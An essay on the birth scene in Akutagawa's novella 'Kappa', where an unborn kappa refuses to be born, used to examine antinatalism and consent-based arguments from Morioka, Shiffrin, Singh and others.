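# Akutagawa's Kappa and the thought experiment of asking the unborn for consent

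## What happens when a kappa is asked whether it wants to be born?

In the fourth chapter of *Kappa*, a novella by the Japanese writer Akutagawa Ryūnosuke (1892–1927), a father asks his child in the womb whether it wants to be born, and the child refuses. Kappa are water creatures of Japanese folklore, and Akutagawa gives them their own country, with factories, law courts, poets and a religion. The magazine *Kaizō* published the novella in March 1927, and Akutagawa killed himself on 24 July of that year, aged thirty-five. He is known abroad mainly for the stories behind Kurosawa Akira's film *Rashōmon*.

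The scene interests philosophers, including Morioka Masahiro, because it bears on antinatalism, the view that human beings, or all beings that can feel, should not be born. One argument for antinatalism is based on consent, the agreement by which a person permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon, for example, may cut open a patient who has agreed to the operation, but ordinarily not one who has refused. Kappa parents can get this permission from a child before it is born, but human parents cannot.

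### The birth in chapter 4

An unnamed narrator records the story that Patient No. 23 in a mental hospital outside Tokyo tells anyone who will listen. The patient says that three summers earlier he set out alone to climb Mount Hotaka, met a kappa as the fog was lifting, chased it and fell down a hole into its country. The kappa there stand about a metre tall and have a civilisation much like Japan's. Under their law he becomes a "specially protected resident", with a small house next door to a doctor named Chak. He also becomes friends with the kappa he had chased, a fisherman named Bag.

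Chapter 4 opens with the patient puzzled that kappa laugh at what humans take seriously, and vice versa. Talk of justice or humanity makes them double over with laughter. When he once discussed birth control with Chak, Chak roared with laughter. The patient demanded to know what was so funny, and Chak replied that considering only the parents' convenience was absurd and far too selfish.

The patient then describes something humans would find funny, the way kappa give birth. He goes to watch the birth of Bag's child. A doctor and a midwife help, as they would at a human birth. But just before the delivery, the father puts his mouth to the mother's genitals, as if speaking into a telephone, and loudly tells the child to think carefully about whether it will be born into this world, and then to answer. Bag kneels and repeats this several times, then gargles with disinfectant from the table.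 *芥川龍之介「河童」の構成について* ("On the Construction of Akutagawa Ryūnosuke's 'Kappa'"), a study from Osaka Shoin Women's University, includes a long excerpt of the Japanese passage.

The child seems a little ill at ease and answers in a small voice that it does not want to be born. It says that inheriting its father's mental illness would be terrible enough, and that it also believes kappa existence is bad. Bag scratches his head in embarrassment. The midwife at once pushes a thick glass tube into the mother and injects some liquid. The mother sighs deeply, as though relieved, and her swollen belly shrinks like a balloon that has lost its hydrogen.

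The child has given two reasons. The first concerns this child and its father, Bag. A kappa with healthy parents could not give it, and a cure for the father's illness would weaken it. The child says the illness "alone" is bad enough, so it may have other inheritances in mind too. The second reason concerns kappa existence in general. In the 2023 English translation by Lisa Hofmann-Kuroda and Allison Markin Powell, excerpted in Asian Review of Books' *“Kappa” by Ryunosuke Akutagawa*, the child believes that "life as a kappa is a poor existence". The Japanese is more abstract and harsher: *kappa-teki sonzai*, existence of the kappa kind, is *warui*, which can mean bad or wrong. If that is true, it counts against the birth of every kappa, including the healthy and the rich. Only this second reason is antinatalist, and it is the sort of general judgement the philosopher David Benatar would later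 argue for. The child offers no argument for it, and nobody in the room tries to change the child's mind.

The adults bring consent into the scene, since the father asks before he acts and the midwife treats a no as final. Neither of the unborn kappa's two reasons for refusing birth is a complaint about consent.

Kappa children walk and talk as soon as they are born, and one is said to have lectured on the existence of God on its twenty-sixth day, though it died in its second month. The chapter then turns to heredity, when the patient sees a poster calling for volunteers to stamp out bad heredity. Healthy kappa, male and female, are to marry unhealthy ones. The eugenicists of Akutagawa's day, by contrast, wanted to keep people they considered unfit from having children. The patient tells a student, Lap, that humans don't do anything like this, and every kappa within earshot laughs at him.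 Lap answers that humans do it without knowing, whenever a son of a good family falls in love with a maid or a daughter with the chauffeur. He adds that the kappa volunteers are nobler than human ones, who kill each other to seize a railway line, but the patient never replies because another kappa has just stolen his fountain pen.

Within a few pages, the kappa deal with bad heredity in two ways. Bag's child declines to inherit it by refusing to be born. The poster's plan is to dilute it over generations through marriages that will produce more children with an unhealthy parent. Presumably those children will also be asked whether they want to be born, and some may refuse as Bag's child did.

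### What the scene turns around

Among humans the decision about a birth belongs to the parents, or to whoever has power over them. Japanese readers in the 1920s were hearing a good deal about who should make it. Sekiguchi Yasuyoshi (2009), in *「河童」を読む* ("Reading 'Kappa'"), connects the chapter with the visit of Margaret Sanger, the American campaigner for birth control, in March 1922. The publisher of *Kaizō* had invited her, and the magazine printed an article in which she claimed that women had a right over their own bodies and therefore a right to choose when to have children. Sekiguchi considers her influence on the novella undeniable. If so, Akutagawa took the choice that Sanger had claimed for the mother, against the state and the husband, and gave it to the child. In Bag's hut nobody consults the mother, who only sighs.

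This makes Chak's laughter less strange than the patient supposes. The critic Sakai Hideyuki, whom the Osaka Shoin study follows here, observes that Chak laughs because human birth control leaves out the person it most concerns, not because kappa have an inverted sense of humour. Chak gives this reason himself, and a human reader can easily follow it and may even agree. The patient, by contrast, never explains what is supposed to be funny about the birth.

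### Satire, despair and a hopeful reading

Two of Akutagawa's letters have shaped the criticism of *Kappa*. On 2 February 1927, while still working on the book, he told the poet Saitō Mokichi that he was writing something in the manner of *Gulliver's Travels*. On 3 April he wrote that it came from disgust (*dégoût*) with everything, above all himself. Chen, in *芥川龍之介の「河童」にみる「狂気」* ("Madness in Akutagawa Ryūnosuke's 'Kappa'"), divides earlier critics into those who read the novella as social satire and those who read it as a record of its author's state of mind. Chen holds that the two readings overlap.

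As satire, the birth scene is a joke that takes family planning to its logical end. The American magazine Time read it that way when the first English translation appeared, writing in *Gulliver in a Kimono* that birth control among the kappa "has been greatly refined and democratized". Sekiguchi also sees a serious question in the scene, which becomes clear if "kappa existence" is replaced with "human existence" in the child's answer: if human existence is fundamentally evil, people might have a right to refuse birth. Sekiguchi suggests that Akutagawa made the narrator a madman as a defence against censorship. The authorities had forced his publisher to blank out many passages of an earlier story, "The General" (1922). If a censor objected to *Kappa*, Akutagawa could reply that these things happen among kappa, and if that failed, that a lunatic had imagined them.

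The case for private despair begins with Akutagawa's mother, who became mentally ill soon after his birth. Her relatives brought him up, and he feared that he would become ill too. Critics have usually seen that fear in the child's first reason, with "father" substituted for "mother". There is a close parallel in "A Fool's Life", which he left behind at his death. Its hero looks at his newborn first son and wonders why this child too has come into a world so full of suffering, and why it is his fate to have such a man for a father. When Akutagawa wrote *Kappa*, he was a father himself and feared passing the illness on. He was also trying to settle the debts of his brother-in-law, who had killed himself under suspicion of arson. He wrote in a letter that he had finished the 106-page manuscript and that it had relieved his gloom a little.

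Kikuchi Hiroshi (1987), in *芥川龍之介「河童」覺え書* ("Notes on Akutagawa Ryūnosuke's 'Kappa'"), remarks that the word "disgust" may have led so many critics to match the novella's births, marriages and quarrels to its author's own circumstances. The match is hard to deny for the child's first reason, but it explains less of the second. A fear of inherited madness is a reason to wish for other parents, and the child goes further. The preface offers a closer parallel to the second reason, because the patient there has come to think of humans roughly what the child thinks of kappa. He ends his story by leaping up and driving his visitors out, calling them stupid, jealous, obscene, conceited, cruel animals.

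The critic Tsukakoshi Kazuo, whom the Osaka Shoin study cites at length, gives the darkest reading of the scene. He grants that it wittily answers the old grievance that nobody began to live by his own will, and that, at a time when the authorities suppressed even birth control, it could be taken as resistance to an unjust criminal law. But the abortion in the hut takes place at the point of delivery, and the fetus can talk with its father and weigh its prospects. Tsukakoshi therefore counts it as a person and calls the injection murder, or at the very least assistance in a suicide. He finds a frightening desolation of spirit in Akutagawa's light, comic treatment of it. Assisted suicide fits the story better than murder, since the midwife acts on the child's own word. But the objection still raises a real difficulty. A child able to answer the question is already somebody, so its refusal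 ends a life that has begun.

Sakamoto Asuka, in *芥川龍之介『河童』における可能性* ("Possibility in Akutagawa Ryūnosuke's 'Kappa'"), finds hope in the same lines, in the manner of the exchange. The child denounces nobody. It speaks softly and with some embarrassment, like someone who is sorry to say a thing but needs the other person to hear it. Its father is abashed and makes no protest. Sakamoto sees this as the conversation Akutagawa could never have with his mother, whose illness put her out of reach. His adoptive family were no substitute, because he felt constrained with them and they had blocked the marriage he wanted as a young man. In his autobiographical stories he could long for his mother, but he could not make her answer without falsifying his life. Fantasy removed that obstacle. On this reading, the child is confessing a fear to the one parent who might forgive it.

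The soft voice and the awkwardness are in the text, and Sakamoto is right that critics looking for despair had overlooked them. They are evidence against reading the answer as a curse on the parents. But the extract Sakamoto relies on ends where Bag scratches his head, and in the next sentence the midwife picks up her tube. If this is a conversation between a frightened child and an accepting parent, the parent accepts the child by letting it remain unborn. Sakamoto's case also depends on reading the father as a mother in disguise, the same substitution the older biographical critics needed.

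### Does the rule fit the rest of kappa society?

Most of the Osaka Shoin study is a list of contradictions in the novella, several of which involve the rule of asking. If fathers always ask, every living kappa agreed to be born, yet they are not a contented people. The poet Tok shoots himself, the judge Pep goes mad after losing his post, and Lap is so miserable that he bends over in the street to look at the world upside down between his legs, and finds it no different. The study concludes that a choice before birth can turn out to be meaningless, and that Tok's suicide proves this.

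Tok's suicide shows that a kappa may agree to be born and come to regret it, because even a precocious fetus cannot foresee its whole life. But his agreement still gave his parents permission to have him, just as a patient's consent gives a surgeon permission to operate even if the operation goes wrong. His suicide does refute the more hopeful idea that kappa would be happy simply because they had chosen to be born.

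Tok's child presents another inconsistency, which is harder to explain. Kappa are supposed to be able to reason about heredity and existence before they are born, yet this child, at two or three, laughs without understanding anything while its father lies dead, and the patient plays with it to keep it amused. Akutagawa wanted a pitiable orphan in that scene, so he wrote a human toddler. If he had portrayed childhood the same way in chapter 4, Bag's unborn child could not have answered his question.

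The harshest contrast is between birth, which requires a kappa's consent, and unemployment, after which the state can kill workers without asking them. New machines put forty or fifty thousand kappa out of work every month. In the month when the patient asks about it, the figure is 64,769, and the price of meat has dropped because the dismissed workers are eaten. When he asks whether they let themselves be killed without protest, Pep says that protesting would do them no good, since there is a law for the slaughter of workers. Chak, who had found human parents so selfish, cheerfully explains that the state is saving these workers the trouble of starving or killing themselves, and that a whiff of gas hurts very little. Chen discusses the law in connection with Pep's madness but does not compare it with the birth scene, although an unborn kappa who knew of the law might have had a third reason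 to refuse birth.

By his own account, Akutagawa wrote *Kappa* faster than anything he had written in years, and the study attributes its loose ends to haste and the state of his nerves. Some of them may be deliberate, since a satirist's invented society doesn't need consistent rules. Either way, a reader who wants to use the scene as a thought experiment gets a question, an answer and an injection, but no settled account of what a kappa would commit to by saying yes.

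### The birth documents of *Erewhon*

Critics have suggested that one of Akutagawa's models was Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the unborn also have a say in their birth. The Erewhonians believe that the unborn live in a world of their own and have everything they need there, but that a few grow restless and pester a married couple until they are taken in. So after a birth, the family has a document drawn up, and someone signs it on the baby's behalf. In it, the baby declares that, of its own free and wicked will, it left a comfortable existence and tormented two people who had never harmed it. The baby asks their pardon and accepts the blame for any defect in its body.

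The Erewhonian birth paper exists to protect the parents by making the child answerable for its own birth. They obtain it after the birth, from a baby that can neither read nor object, so adults invent the child's consent and write it down in its name. Bag asks before the birth and loses the child when it refuses. The two stories also differ on who is to blame. Erewhonians believe the unborn must take whatever parents chance allots them, and the baby then apologises for its own defects. Bag's child knows who its father is and what illness he has, and tells him that this illness is its first reason for refusing to be born.

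## How does Morioka use the scene, and what does he say about missing consent?

The philosopher Morioka Masahiro cites the birth scene once in *What Is Antinatalism?* (2021), as literary history, in an appendix on how antinatalism came to Japan. In an earlier chapter, which does not mention *Kappa*, he criticises the missing-consent argument, that having a child is wrong because the child has not agreed to be born. He never applies this criticism to the scene, although the scene is a good test of it.

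### A place in Japanese literature

In the appendix, Morioka retells the scene in one sentence that includes the question, the refusal and both reasons but omits the midwife's injection and the conversation about birth control. He pairs *Kappa* with Dazai Osamu's *The Setting Sun* (1947), in which a woman says that human life is miserable and that everyone really thinks it would be better not to have been born. She also wants to be glad she was born. Morioka concludes that birth negation and birth affirmation, the gladness she wants, have been "among the most important themes in modern Japanese literature".

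Morioka also gives examples from outside the novel, which helps because two novels alone are little evidence for the claim. He writes that for centuries many Japanese Buddhists hoped to leave a hellish world for the Pure Land in the west. In George Akiyama's manga *Ashura* (1970), a boy cries that he wishes he had never been born. In a 1998 Pokémon film, the artificial creature Mewtwo demands to know who asked humans to make it. Mewtwo's complaint is closer to the missing-consent argument than anything Bag's child says.

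Corbeil's *I'm Sorry for Being Born* (2021) describes antinatalism as mostly foreign to the Japanese intellectual tradition, though its title comes from a subtitle by Dazai. The disagreement is partly about what counts as antinatalism. Laments about birth are old in Japan, but Morioka himself dates the academic discussion there to 2007–2009.

Morioka's other writings add little about the scene. His Japanese book of October 2020, whose title means "Is It Better Never to Have Been Born?", by his account covers the Upanishads, early Buddhism, Goethe, Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, Cioran and Benatar; he does not list Akutagawa. *リヴカ・ワインバーグの出産許容性原理について* ("On Rivka Weinberg's Principle of Procreative Permissibility"; Morioka, 2020), an essay from earlier that year that he said would go into the book, discusses consent to birth at length without mentioning *Kappa*. The second edition of *What Is Antinatalism?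 And Other Essays* (Morioka, 2024) reprints the 2021 essay, and the changes he announced were two extra chapters and corrections to the English.

### Birth negation and procreation negation

Morioka divides antinatalism into birth negation, the view that people should not have been born, and procreation negation, the view that people should not have children. A person may hold either view without the other. For example, someone may regret having been born but not judge parents, or may think that being born is often no misfortune but still believe that having children is always wrong.

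He also separates a universal judgement from a personal lament. The chorus in Sophocles' *Oedipus at Colonus* declares that it is best for anyone never to be born. Goethe's Faust, finding that Gretchen has gone mad, wishes he himself had never been born. Morioka counts only the universal judgement as antinatalist, and calls the personal lament "fertile soil" for it.

The kappa child's answer fits these categories well, though Morioka does not apply them to it. The child's dread of its father's illness is personal, and its belief that kappa existence is bad is universal. Both express birth negation, but the case is odd because the child is judging a birth that has not happened yet. Unlike Faust, who can only wish he had not been born, the child can still prevent its birth.

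Bag's question bears on procreation negation because it concerns whether he may have this child. Bag does not think that having children is wrong. He would have welcomed the child if it had said yes, and other kappa are born every day under the same custom. Under that custom, whether a birth is right depends on the child's answer, while an antinatalist holds that birth is wrong in every case. The child also says nothing about whether other kappa should have children.

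Some Japanese antinatalists would not consider the unborn child in *Kappa* a fellow antinatalist. In *無生殖協会の目指すもの* ("What the Association of Anti-Procreationism Aims For"), Furuno Yūichi and Hozumi Asagi (2021) told Morioka in an interview that he had added birth negation to a view that most of its adherents held about not having children. Hozumi worried that journalists would consult Morioka and then teach the public his version. Nakagawa Yūichi (2020), in *産むことと生まれてきたこと* ("Giving Birth and Having Been Born"), likewise considers the wish never to have been born only one side of contemporary antinatalism, and not its most important argument.

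### Nobody to ask

The missing-consent argument is an argument for procreation negation, and in his March 2020 essay Morioka called it the most powerful ground for telling everyone to stop having children. He explained that, in its pure form, it would hold even if the world were like heaven and every child were certain to be happy. He compared this to the case of a skilled swindler whose victims never discover the fraud and live happily until they die. Their happiness does not make the fraud lawful, and a child's later happiness would likewise not by itself justify creating it without asking.

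By 2021 Morioka had answered the argument by saying that consent requires a "subject of consent", somebody to give it, and that no such subject exists before birth. Forcing something on an existing person without consent can be wrong, but he thinks this reasoning does not apply when there is no subject. The lack of consent therefore cannot show that having a child is wrong or that it is permissible, so parents cannot defend their choice by pointing out that nobody refused.

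An antinatalist may reply that the child will certainly exist later, and will then suffer without having agreed to it. Morioka thinks this turns the argument into one about pain, which he rejects separately. Someone who says it is better not to exist than to exist and suffer has to explain why the joys of a life never count. A person who has suffered and later found happiness may think their life is no worse than never having existed, and Morioka finds nothing in the argument from pain that proves them wrong.

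Nagato Yūsuke (2021), in *出生における同意の不在* ("The Absence of Consent in Birth"), takes up the point that the criticism applies to both sides. He begins with Raphael Samuel, a 27-year-old from Mumbai who announced in 2019 that he was suing his parents for having him without his consent. Samuel enjoyed his life and got on well with his parents, who asked how they could have obtained his consent. Nagato observes that many people who aren't antinatalists also rely on consent, by assuming that a child would have agreed to be born if anyone could have asked. If there is no subject before birth, they have no more right to presume consent than Samuel has to complain that he didn't give it.

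Morioka also considers the grown child who asks her parents, "Why did you give birth to me", when she had not consented. He calls this an incorrect question because it assumes that she existed before birth and could have consented. If she means that she would not be suffering if they had not had her, he finds the accusation one-sided, because she could equally ask why they married, why they did not kill themselves when they were young, or why her grandparents had children. She could even blame Japan for losing the war, if her parents would otherwise never have had her. A grievance against one's own parents is also very different from the view that nobody should have children.

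The comparison with the war is weaker than the rest. Parents who plan a pregnancy are trying to have a child and know that someone will have to live the life they are starting, whereas Japan did not lose the war in order to bring this woman into the world. Anyone's birth has many causes, but only a few people decided on it. Morioka is right that this does not make the parents guilty of ignoring a refusal, but it does give the daughter a reason to put her question to them rather than to her grandparents or the state.

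### A subject in the womb

In *Kappa*, Akutagawa supplies the subject that Morioka says is missing. Bag's child can understand the question and refuse, so Morioka's criticism does not apply. If Bag had heard the refusal and told the midwife to deliver the child anyway, he would have forced something on someone who had refused it, which Morioka accepts can be wrong.

But the child has been alive for months when Bag asks whether it wants to leave the womb. Bag and his wife conceived it without its consent, just as human parents do, so a strict defender of the missing-consent argument could turn Chak's complaint about human parents against the kappa. The child also fears heredity, but it received whatever it inherited from its father at conception. Refusing to be born can only spare it from living with the result.

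When Morioka writes that there is no subject "before birth", he does not separate the time before conception, when nobody exists, from pregnancy, when a human fetus exists but cannot understand a question or give permission. Akutagawa removes the obstacle during pregnancy by making the fetus talk, but there is still nobody to ask before conception. Human readers who wish they had been given the kappa child's choice are imagining that they already existed and were waiting to be asked.

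Asking Bag's question earlier would not help. Before conception, the question would be about coming into existence, but there would be no child to answer it. The unborn in Butler's *Erewhon* can choose because they already live somewhere else, but for them birth is a move from one life to another, and nobody has asked them whether they wanted the earlier one.

What kappa children agree to limits what they can complain about later. Nagato explains that a person who consents gives up the right to demand that the other party hold back and the right to blame them for going ahead. A kappa that has said yes could hardly reproach its father later for letting it be born, though it could still ask why he had conceived it.

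### Victims who do not exist yet

A strong reply to Morioka is that someone can be wronged by an act done before they existed. Suppose a man sets a trap in a wood, and twelve years later it breaks the leg of a ten-year-old girl. He has wronged her, even though she did not exist when he set it. So the child's nonexistence when the parents act is not enough to show that they wrong nobody.

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, gives an example that concerns consent more directly. Somebody builds a robot that lies dormant for twenty-five years, then picks a random twenty-year-old and forcibly performs cosmetic surgery that radically changes the victim's appearance. Even if the surgery were an improvement, it would violate the victim's autonomy, the authority to decide such things for oneself. The builder arranged this violation about five years before the victim was born.

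Pruss argues against antinatalism. Some antinatalists hold that parents cannot consent on behalf of a child who does not exist yet, and he replies that in that case nobody could violate such a child's autonomy either. He thinks people can both consent for a future child and violate that child's autonomy. For example, parents who are afraid of forgetting the paperwork could sign one form for all their present and future children, permitting the amputation of a leg if gangrene cannot be treated otherwise.

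The examples of the trap and the robot show that people can harm someone, or override someone's will, by acting before that person exists. Parents who conceived a child knowing that its life would be torment could not excuse themselves by saying that the child did not exist at the time. Morioka accepts something close to this. He writes that if unknown radiation fell on the earth and condemned every newborn to unbearable suffering for life, people should refrain from having children.

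However, the girl in the wood would have had a sound leg if the man had set no trap, whereas a child whose parents had not conceived it would have had no life at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several intuitions, including that giving someone a flawed existence doesn't make things worse for them if their life is worth having and they could not have existed otherwise. Philosophers dispute this intuition, but the trap example doesn't refute it, because the trap did not bring the girl into existence.

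The robot case also differs from birth in when consent could be sought. The victim is twenty when the robot arrives, so it could ask before it operates. Parents cannot ask first, because their child can answer only after being born. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, discusses a similar difficulty about altering genes that later generations will inherit. He argues that consent must come before the act it permits. If an owner approves of a theft afterwards, the theft does not become a loan, and the approval is closer to forgiveness. By the same reasoning, a daughter's later gratitude does not give her parents permission, and her regret does not mean that they ignored a refusal.

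Gunderson goes further and argues that only those who can in some sense consent have a right not to be treated without consent. He still thinks some acts can be wrong because they thwart the autonomy of people who don't exist yet, but he would deny that the lack of consent is what makes them wrong. The trap example shows only that people have a right not to be maimed, so to answer him, a defender of the missing-consent argument would have to show that they also have a right not to be created without permission.

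The defender can avoid claiming such an unusual right by appealing to harms that come after birth. In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) states the argument this way: parents impose serious and lasting harm on their children without consent, and without needing to do so to spare them anything worse. He thinks the argument remains a serious challenge to having children. Illness and grief strike people who exist and never agreed to them, as the trap struck the girl. This version does not require that pain outweigh every joy, so Morioka would be too hasty in calling it the argument from pain again. One can object to an operation done without consent while admitting that it did more good than harm. Magnusson's version does require that parents count as imposing the harms of a life when they begin it, and that the life's benefits cannot justify those harms.

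### Morioka's duty to answer

In 2020 Morioka was less sure than in 2021 that the problem of consent disappears. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg thinks that people may have children on two conditions. They must want to raise and love the child, and they must keep its risks within reason. Morioka proposed a third condition, the "principle of responsibility". Would-be parents must resolve to answer sincerely if their child comes to think it would have been better not to be born and asks why they had it. He also included the principle in his 2020 book.

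Morioka's principle reverses the roles in Akutagawa's story, where the father asks and the child answers before the birth. Under the principle, the parent answers the child's question, perhaps twenty years after the birth. Morioka gives no general rule for what the parent should say. If the child keeps such thoughts to itself, the parent owes no answer. Parents must also not interfere with the child's freedom to hold these thoughts or to decide against having children. Nagato thinks reasonable people could accept the condition.

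The duty is compatible with Morioka's later criticism of the grown child's question. A daughter who complains that she never consented may be wrong to think she could have, but she can still ask her parents why they wanted a child, since they know the answer. Morioka describes answering as a responsibility of parents who have brought a child into existence by force. He doubts that meeting all three conditions would excuse them, because even a child who faced no risk would not have consented. He also finds no convincing ground for forbidding people to have children, and leaves the matter open.

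Morioka tries out one answer, "I had you in order to love you", and imagines how the child might respond. The child might object that the parents could just as well have loved another child, such as a brother or sister or an adopted one, and that perhaps they had a child to satisfy their own wish for someone to love. The child might also ask whether they had thought beforehand about what they would do if they found they couldn't love it.

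## Can parents rely on the answer a child would have given?

Human parents cannot put Bag's question to their child, so people who defend having children often look for a substitute for the child's answer. Parents may claim to consent on the child's behalf, or treat the child's willingness to go on living as agreement. Most often they appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement the child would have given if asked. Raphael Samuel's complaint against his parents is a good test of all three.

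### The lawsuit Samuel announced

Samuel seems never to have filed the suit he announced in 2019. Despite its headline, FOX 2 Detroit's *India man sues parents for giving birth to him 'without consent'* reports only that he planned to sue. In Christian Today's *Mother responds to son wanting to sue for giving birth to him*, he was still considering it. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, reports that he had found no lawyer to represent him and no judge willing to hear the case, and that he wanted one dollar in damages, mainly to make a public statement. According to GBC Ghana Online, he also argued that people who did not ask to be born should be paid for life.

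Samuel compares birth to a kidnapping, which takes a person somewhere against his will. The comparison fails for the reason Morioka gives, since before conception there was no Samuel with a will to override. Samuel makes a better argument in a manifesto that Nagato quotes. He replied to critics who called him an escapist that he even welcomes a little suffering of his own, but would not make somebody else suffer without their consent, least of all a defenceless baby.

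In a statement reprinted by Legal Reader, Raphael Samuel's mother, Kavita Karnad Samuel, a lawyer like his father, promised to accept her fault if he could explain how his parents might have asked him. Her reply answers the charge that they neglected to ask him, but not the charge that they went ahead knowing they could not. When a surgeon cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, she may have to stop his bleeding anyway, but she may not straighten his nose.

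### Gold from the air

The philosopher Seana Valentine Shiffrin built an argument on this difference in a 1999 article, "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm". She counts pain, broken limbs, disability and death as harms even when the person would otherwise have been worse off. A rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out therefore both harms and benefits her. Shiffrin thinks all harms make a person endure her life when she would otherwise be directing it. Someone who chooses to undergo a harm keeps her life closer to her will, which is why people may accept risks for themselves that they may not impose on others.

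Rescuers may break an unconscious man's ribs while massaging his heart, because he would otherwise die. Shiffrin thinks they may not injure him comparably just to give him a pure benefit, a good that is not itself the removal or prevention of a harm. Her examples include an extraordinary memory, twenty extra IQ points and the ability to drink heavily without ill effects. Many people might accept a broken arm in exchange for one of these, but nobody may break a stranger's arm on the assumption that the stranger would accept.

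Shiffrin illustrates the point with a rich man, Wealthy, whose neighbours on a nearby island don't need money. He wants to share his fortune with them anyway and has no other way to deliver it, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold from his plane, taking care to avoid hitting anyone. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Even if the gold leaves Unlucky better off overall, Wealthy exposed him to injury without his consent, and did not do so to prevent a greater harm. Shiffrin describes ordinary procreation in similar terms.

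Wealthy might say that Unlucky would have agreed. Shiffrin asks what that means: that his agreement was certain, that it was likely, or that reason required it? She observes that people presume consent when someone acts to avert a greater harm, unless they have evidence against it, and presume refusal when someone does harm to bestow a greater benefit. She gives four reasons against presuming consent to birth:

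- If the parents do nothing, no great harm comes to the child.
- If they go ahead, the child may suffer very severe harms.
- The child can escape the condition they impose only at a high cost.
- The presumption does not rest on anything about the particular person who will bear the burden.

The first of Shiffrin's four reasons matters most. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious stranger whose leg must be amputated. The loss is severe and permanent, and the surgeon knows nothing about him, so the other three reasons apply to him much as they do to a future child. The surgeon may still operate because he will die if she doesn't, whereas parents face no such emergency when they decide to have a child.

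### Suing over one's own life

Shiffrin's article concerns wrongful-life suits, in which a child claims damages for having been born. In a typical case Nagato gives, a pregnant woman catches rubella, and her doctor wrongly assures her that the child will be unaffected. She would have had an abortion if given the correct prognosis, so the child, born disabled, sues the doctor for the harm of its own life. Courts in most countries have rejected such claims, and Nagato names the Perruche case in France as the exception.

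A Japanese court considered a related claim in 2014. Koga Tōru (2022) describes the case in *生きること自体が「誤り」である生命について* ("On Lives That Are 'Wrongful' in Themselves"). A doctor in Hakodate misreported the result of a prenatal test in 2011, and the mother gave birth to a baby with Down's syndrome, who had severe complications and died after three and a half months. The parents claimed ten million yen for themselves because the mistake had taken away their choice of an abortion. As the baby's heirs, they claimed about 21.7 million yen more for its suffering and death. The court found no causal link between the doctor's mistake and the birth, and awarded damages only for the parents' own distress.

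Years before this case, the sociologist Katō Shūichi had attacked the reasoning behind the larger claim. He argued that a person who does not exist can say nothing, so anyone who speaks for them can attribute any opinion to them. Katō calls this a fraud that lends weight to the speaker's own view. Koga thinks the criticism is accurate but too broad, since it would also apply to people who invoke the grief of the war dead to prevent another war. He argues that people who want to live well with others have to imagine lives they cannot know from the inside.

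Katō's criticism also applies to parents who are confident that their child would have said yes, because they supply an opinion for somebody who doesn't exist. Bag's child does exist and names the illness it fears, so nobody has to speak for it.

Shiffrin argues that the burdens of life make it wrong to have a child "without undertaking a commitment to share or alleviate" them, though she did not want to forbid people to have children. Her view makes wrongful-life suits seem less of a legal oddity, because every parent has imposed burdens and owes something for them. She accepts that in theory every child has grounds to sue, but she expects few to do so, since most are glad to have been born and most parents give them enough support. Family feeling also holds people back, and courts do not enforce every moral claim. Samuel's demand for lifelong payment is a crude version of her idea, but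 on her account his parents may already have met their obligation by bringing him up well.

### The tour guide and the sunset

In *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Asheel Singh (2018) rules out a justification for having children that Shiffrin left open. Singh draws from her work the principle that one may knowingly do more than trivial harm to someone who has not consented only if one reasonably expects to spare them a harm and the harm done is the lesser of the two. Having a child fails this test because conceiving someone does not spare that person any harm.

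Singh leaves out Shiffrin's commitment to share the child's burdens. He doubts that making amends later can make a wrongful act permissible, though it may reflect better on the parents. He is right about a motorist who runs someone over and then pays the hospital bill, but the parents Shiffrin describes make their commitment before the birth. A surgeon's arrangements for aftercare can affect whether she should operate at all, and the parents' commitment might matter in the same way.

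Singh then distinguishes two kinds of hypothetical consent. One depends on the aims of a particular person. If Wealthy knew his neighbours well enough to be nearly sure that they would risk a broken arm for gold, people might judge him less severely. Parents cannot know their future child this well, because it has no preferences yet. They know their own genes and circumstances, but Singh points out that children of the same parents often want very different things.

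The other kind is based on what any reasonable person ought to accept. Governments appeal to something like it when they make children go to school or make cigarettes harder to buy. Singh does not object to such measures, but he notes that they protect people from ignorance and disease. Because they prevent harm, they don't justify harming someone for a pure benefit.

Singh tests whether a benefit could ever be good enough to justify harming someone by imagining a train carrying sleeping tourists across a rainforest. Their guide sees a magnificent sunset that will be over in moments, and wakes everyone with a mild electric shock through their seats and bunks. Missing the sunset would not have harmed them, so the guide has hurt them purely to give them a benefit, yet complaining would seem ungrateful. Singh accepts this, but then raises the voltage until the shock might burn and scar some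 of the passengers. He doubts that the guide could still assume they would all agree to it. He argues that the harms of life are serious and lasting, and that people can escape them only by dying.

The example supports a limit on how much harm one may do for someone's pleasure, but whether it applies to birth is less clear. The passengers already have lives, and the sunset is a small addition to them, as the gold is to people who need no money. A life includes every sunset and everything else the person will ever value. Our reluctance to injure people for luxuries may partly reflect how little the luxuries matter. However, a passenger who sleeps through the sunset has at least missed something, while a child who is never created does not exist to miss its life. Singh admits that he cannot find a close analogy, since only procreation creates the person who receives both the harm and the benefit.

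He criticises the easy assumption that the child would have agreed, but he does not conclude that all procreation is wrong either, and calls the debate "far from settled". He suggests that a better defence of having children might appeal to something other than welfare, such as human dignity.

### Deciding for the child

Weinberg requires parents to keep a child's risks within reason. To test this, they must imagine that they are the child and will go on living, and ask whether it would be irrational to accept those risks as the condition of being born. A couple who might pass on a disease, for example, would have to consider the question as the person who may inherit it.

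Singh would not press Morioka's objection that limiting the risks does not address the lack of consent. He thinks that if life contained only trivial harms, even many antinatalists would let people have children. The disagreement is over whether creating someone without asking is wrong when it does no harm. If Morioka was right in 2021 that the lack of consent proves nothing either way, Weinberg did not need to address it.

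Weinberg also denies that children have a right to consent, which leaves parents free to decide on their behalf. Singh replies that the harm still needs a justification, whoever is entitled to decide.

Pruss defends the parents' decision by comparing it with surgery on a small child, for which the parents' consent is enough. An antinatalist might answer that their consent is enough only because the child would otherwise die in pain. So Pruss imagines an unconscious child with a gangrenous leg who would die painlessly without surgery. The parents may still have the leg amputated, although the child never agreed and will have to live without it as an adult.

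Shiffrin can answer that she counts death as a harm whether or not it hurts, so the amputation is still a rescue. The comparison would help parents only if there were a case in which they may consent to a serious injury that brings their child only a pure benefit. If a clinic offered to break a healthy boy's arm to raise his IQ by twenty points, his parents' consent would hardly be enough to justify it.

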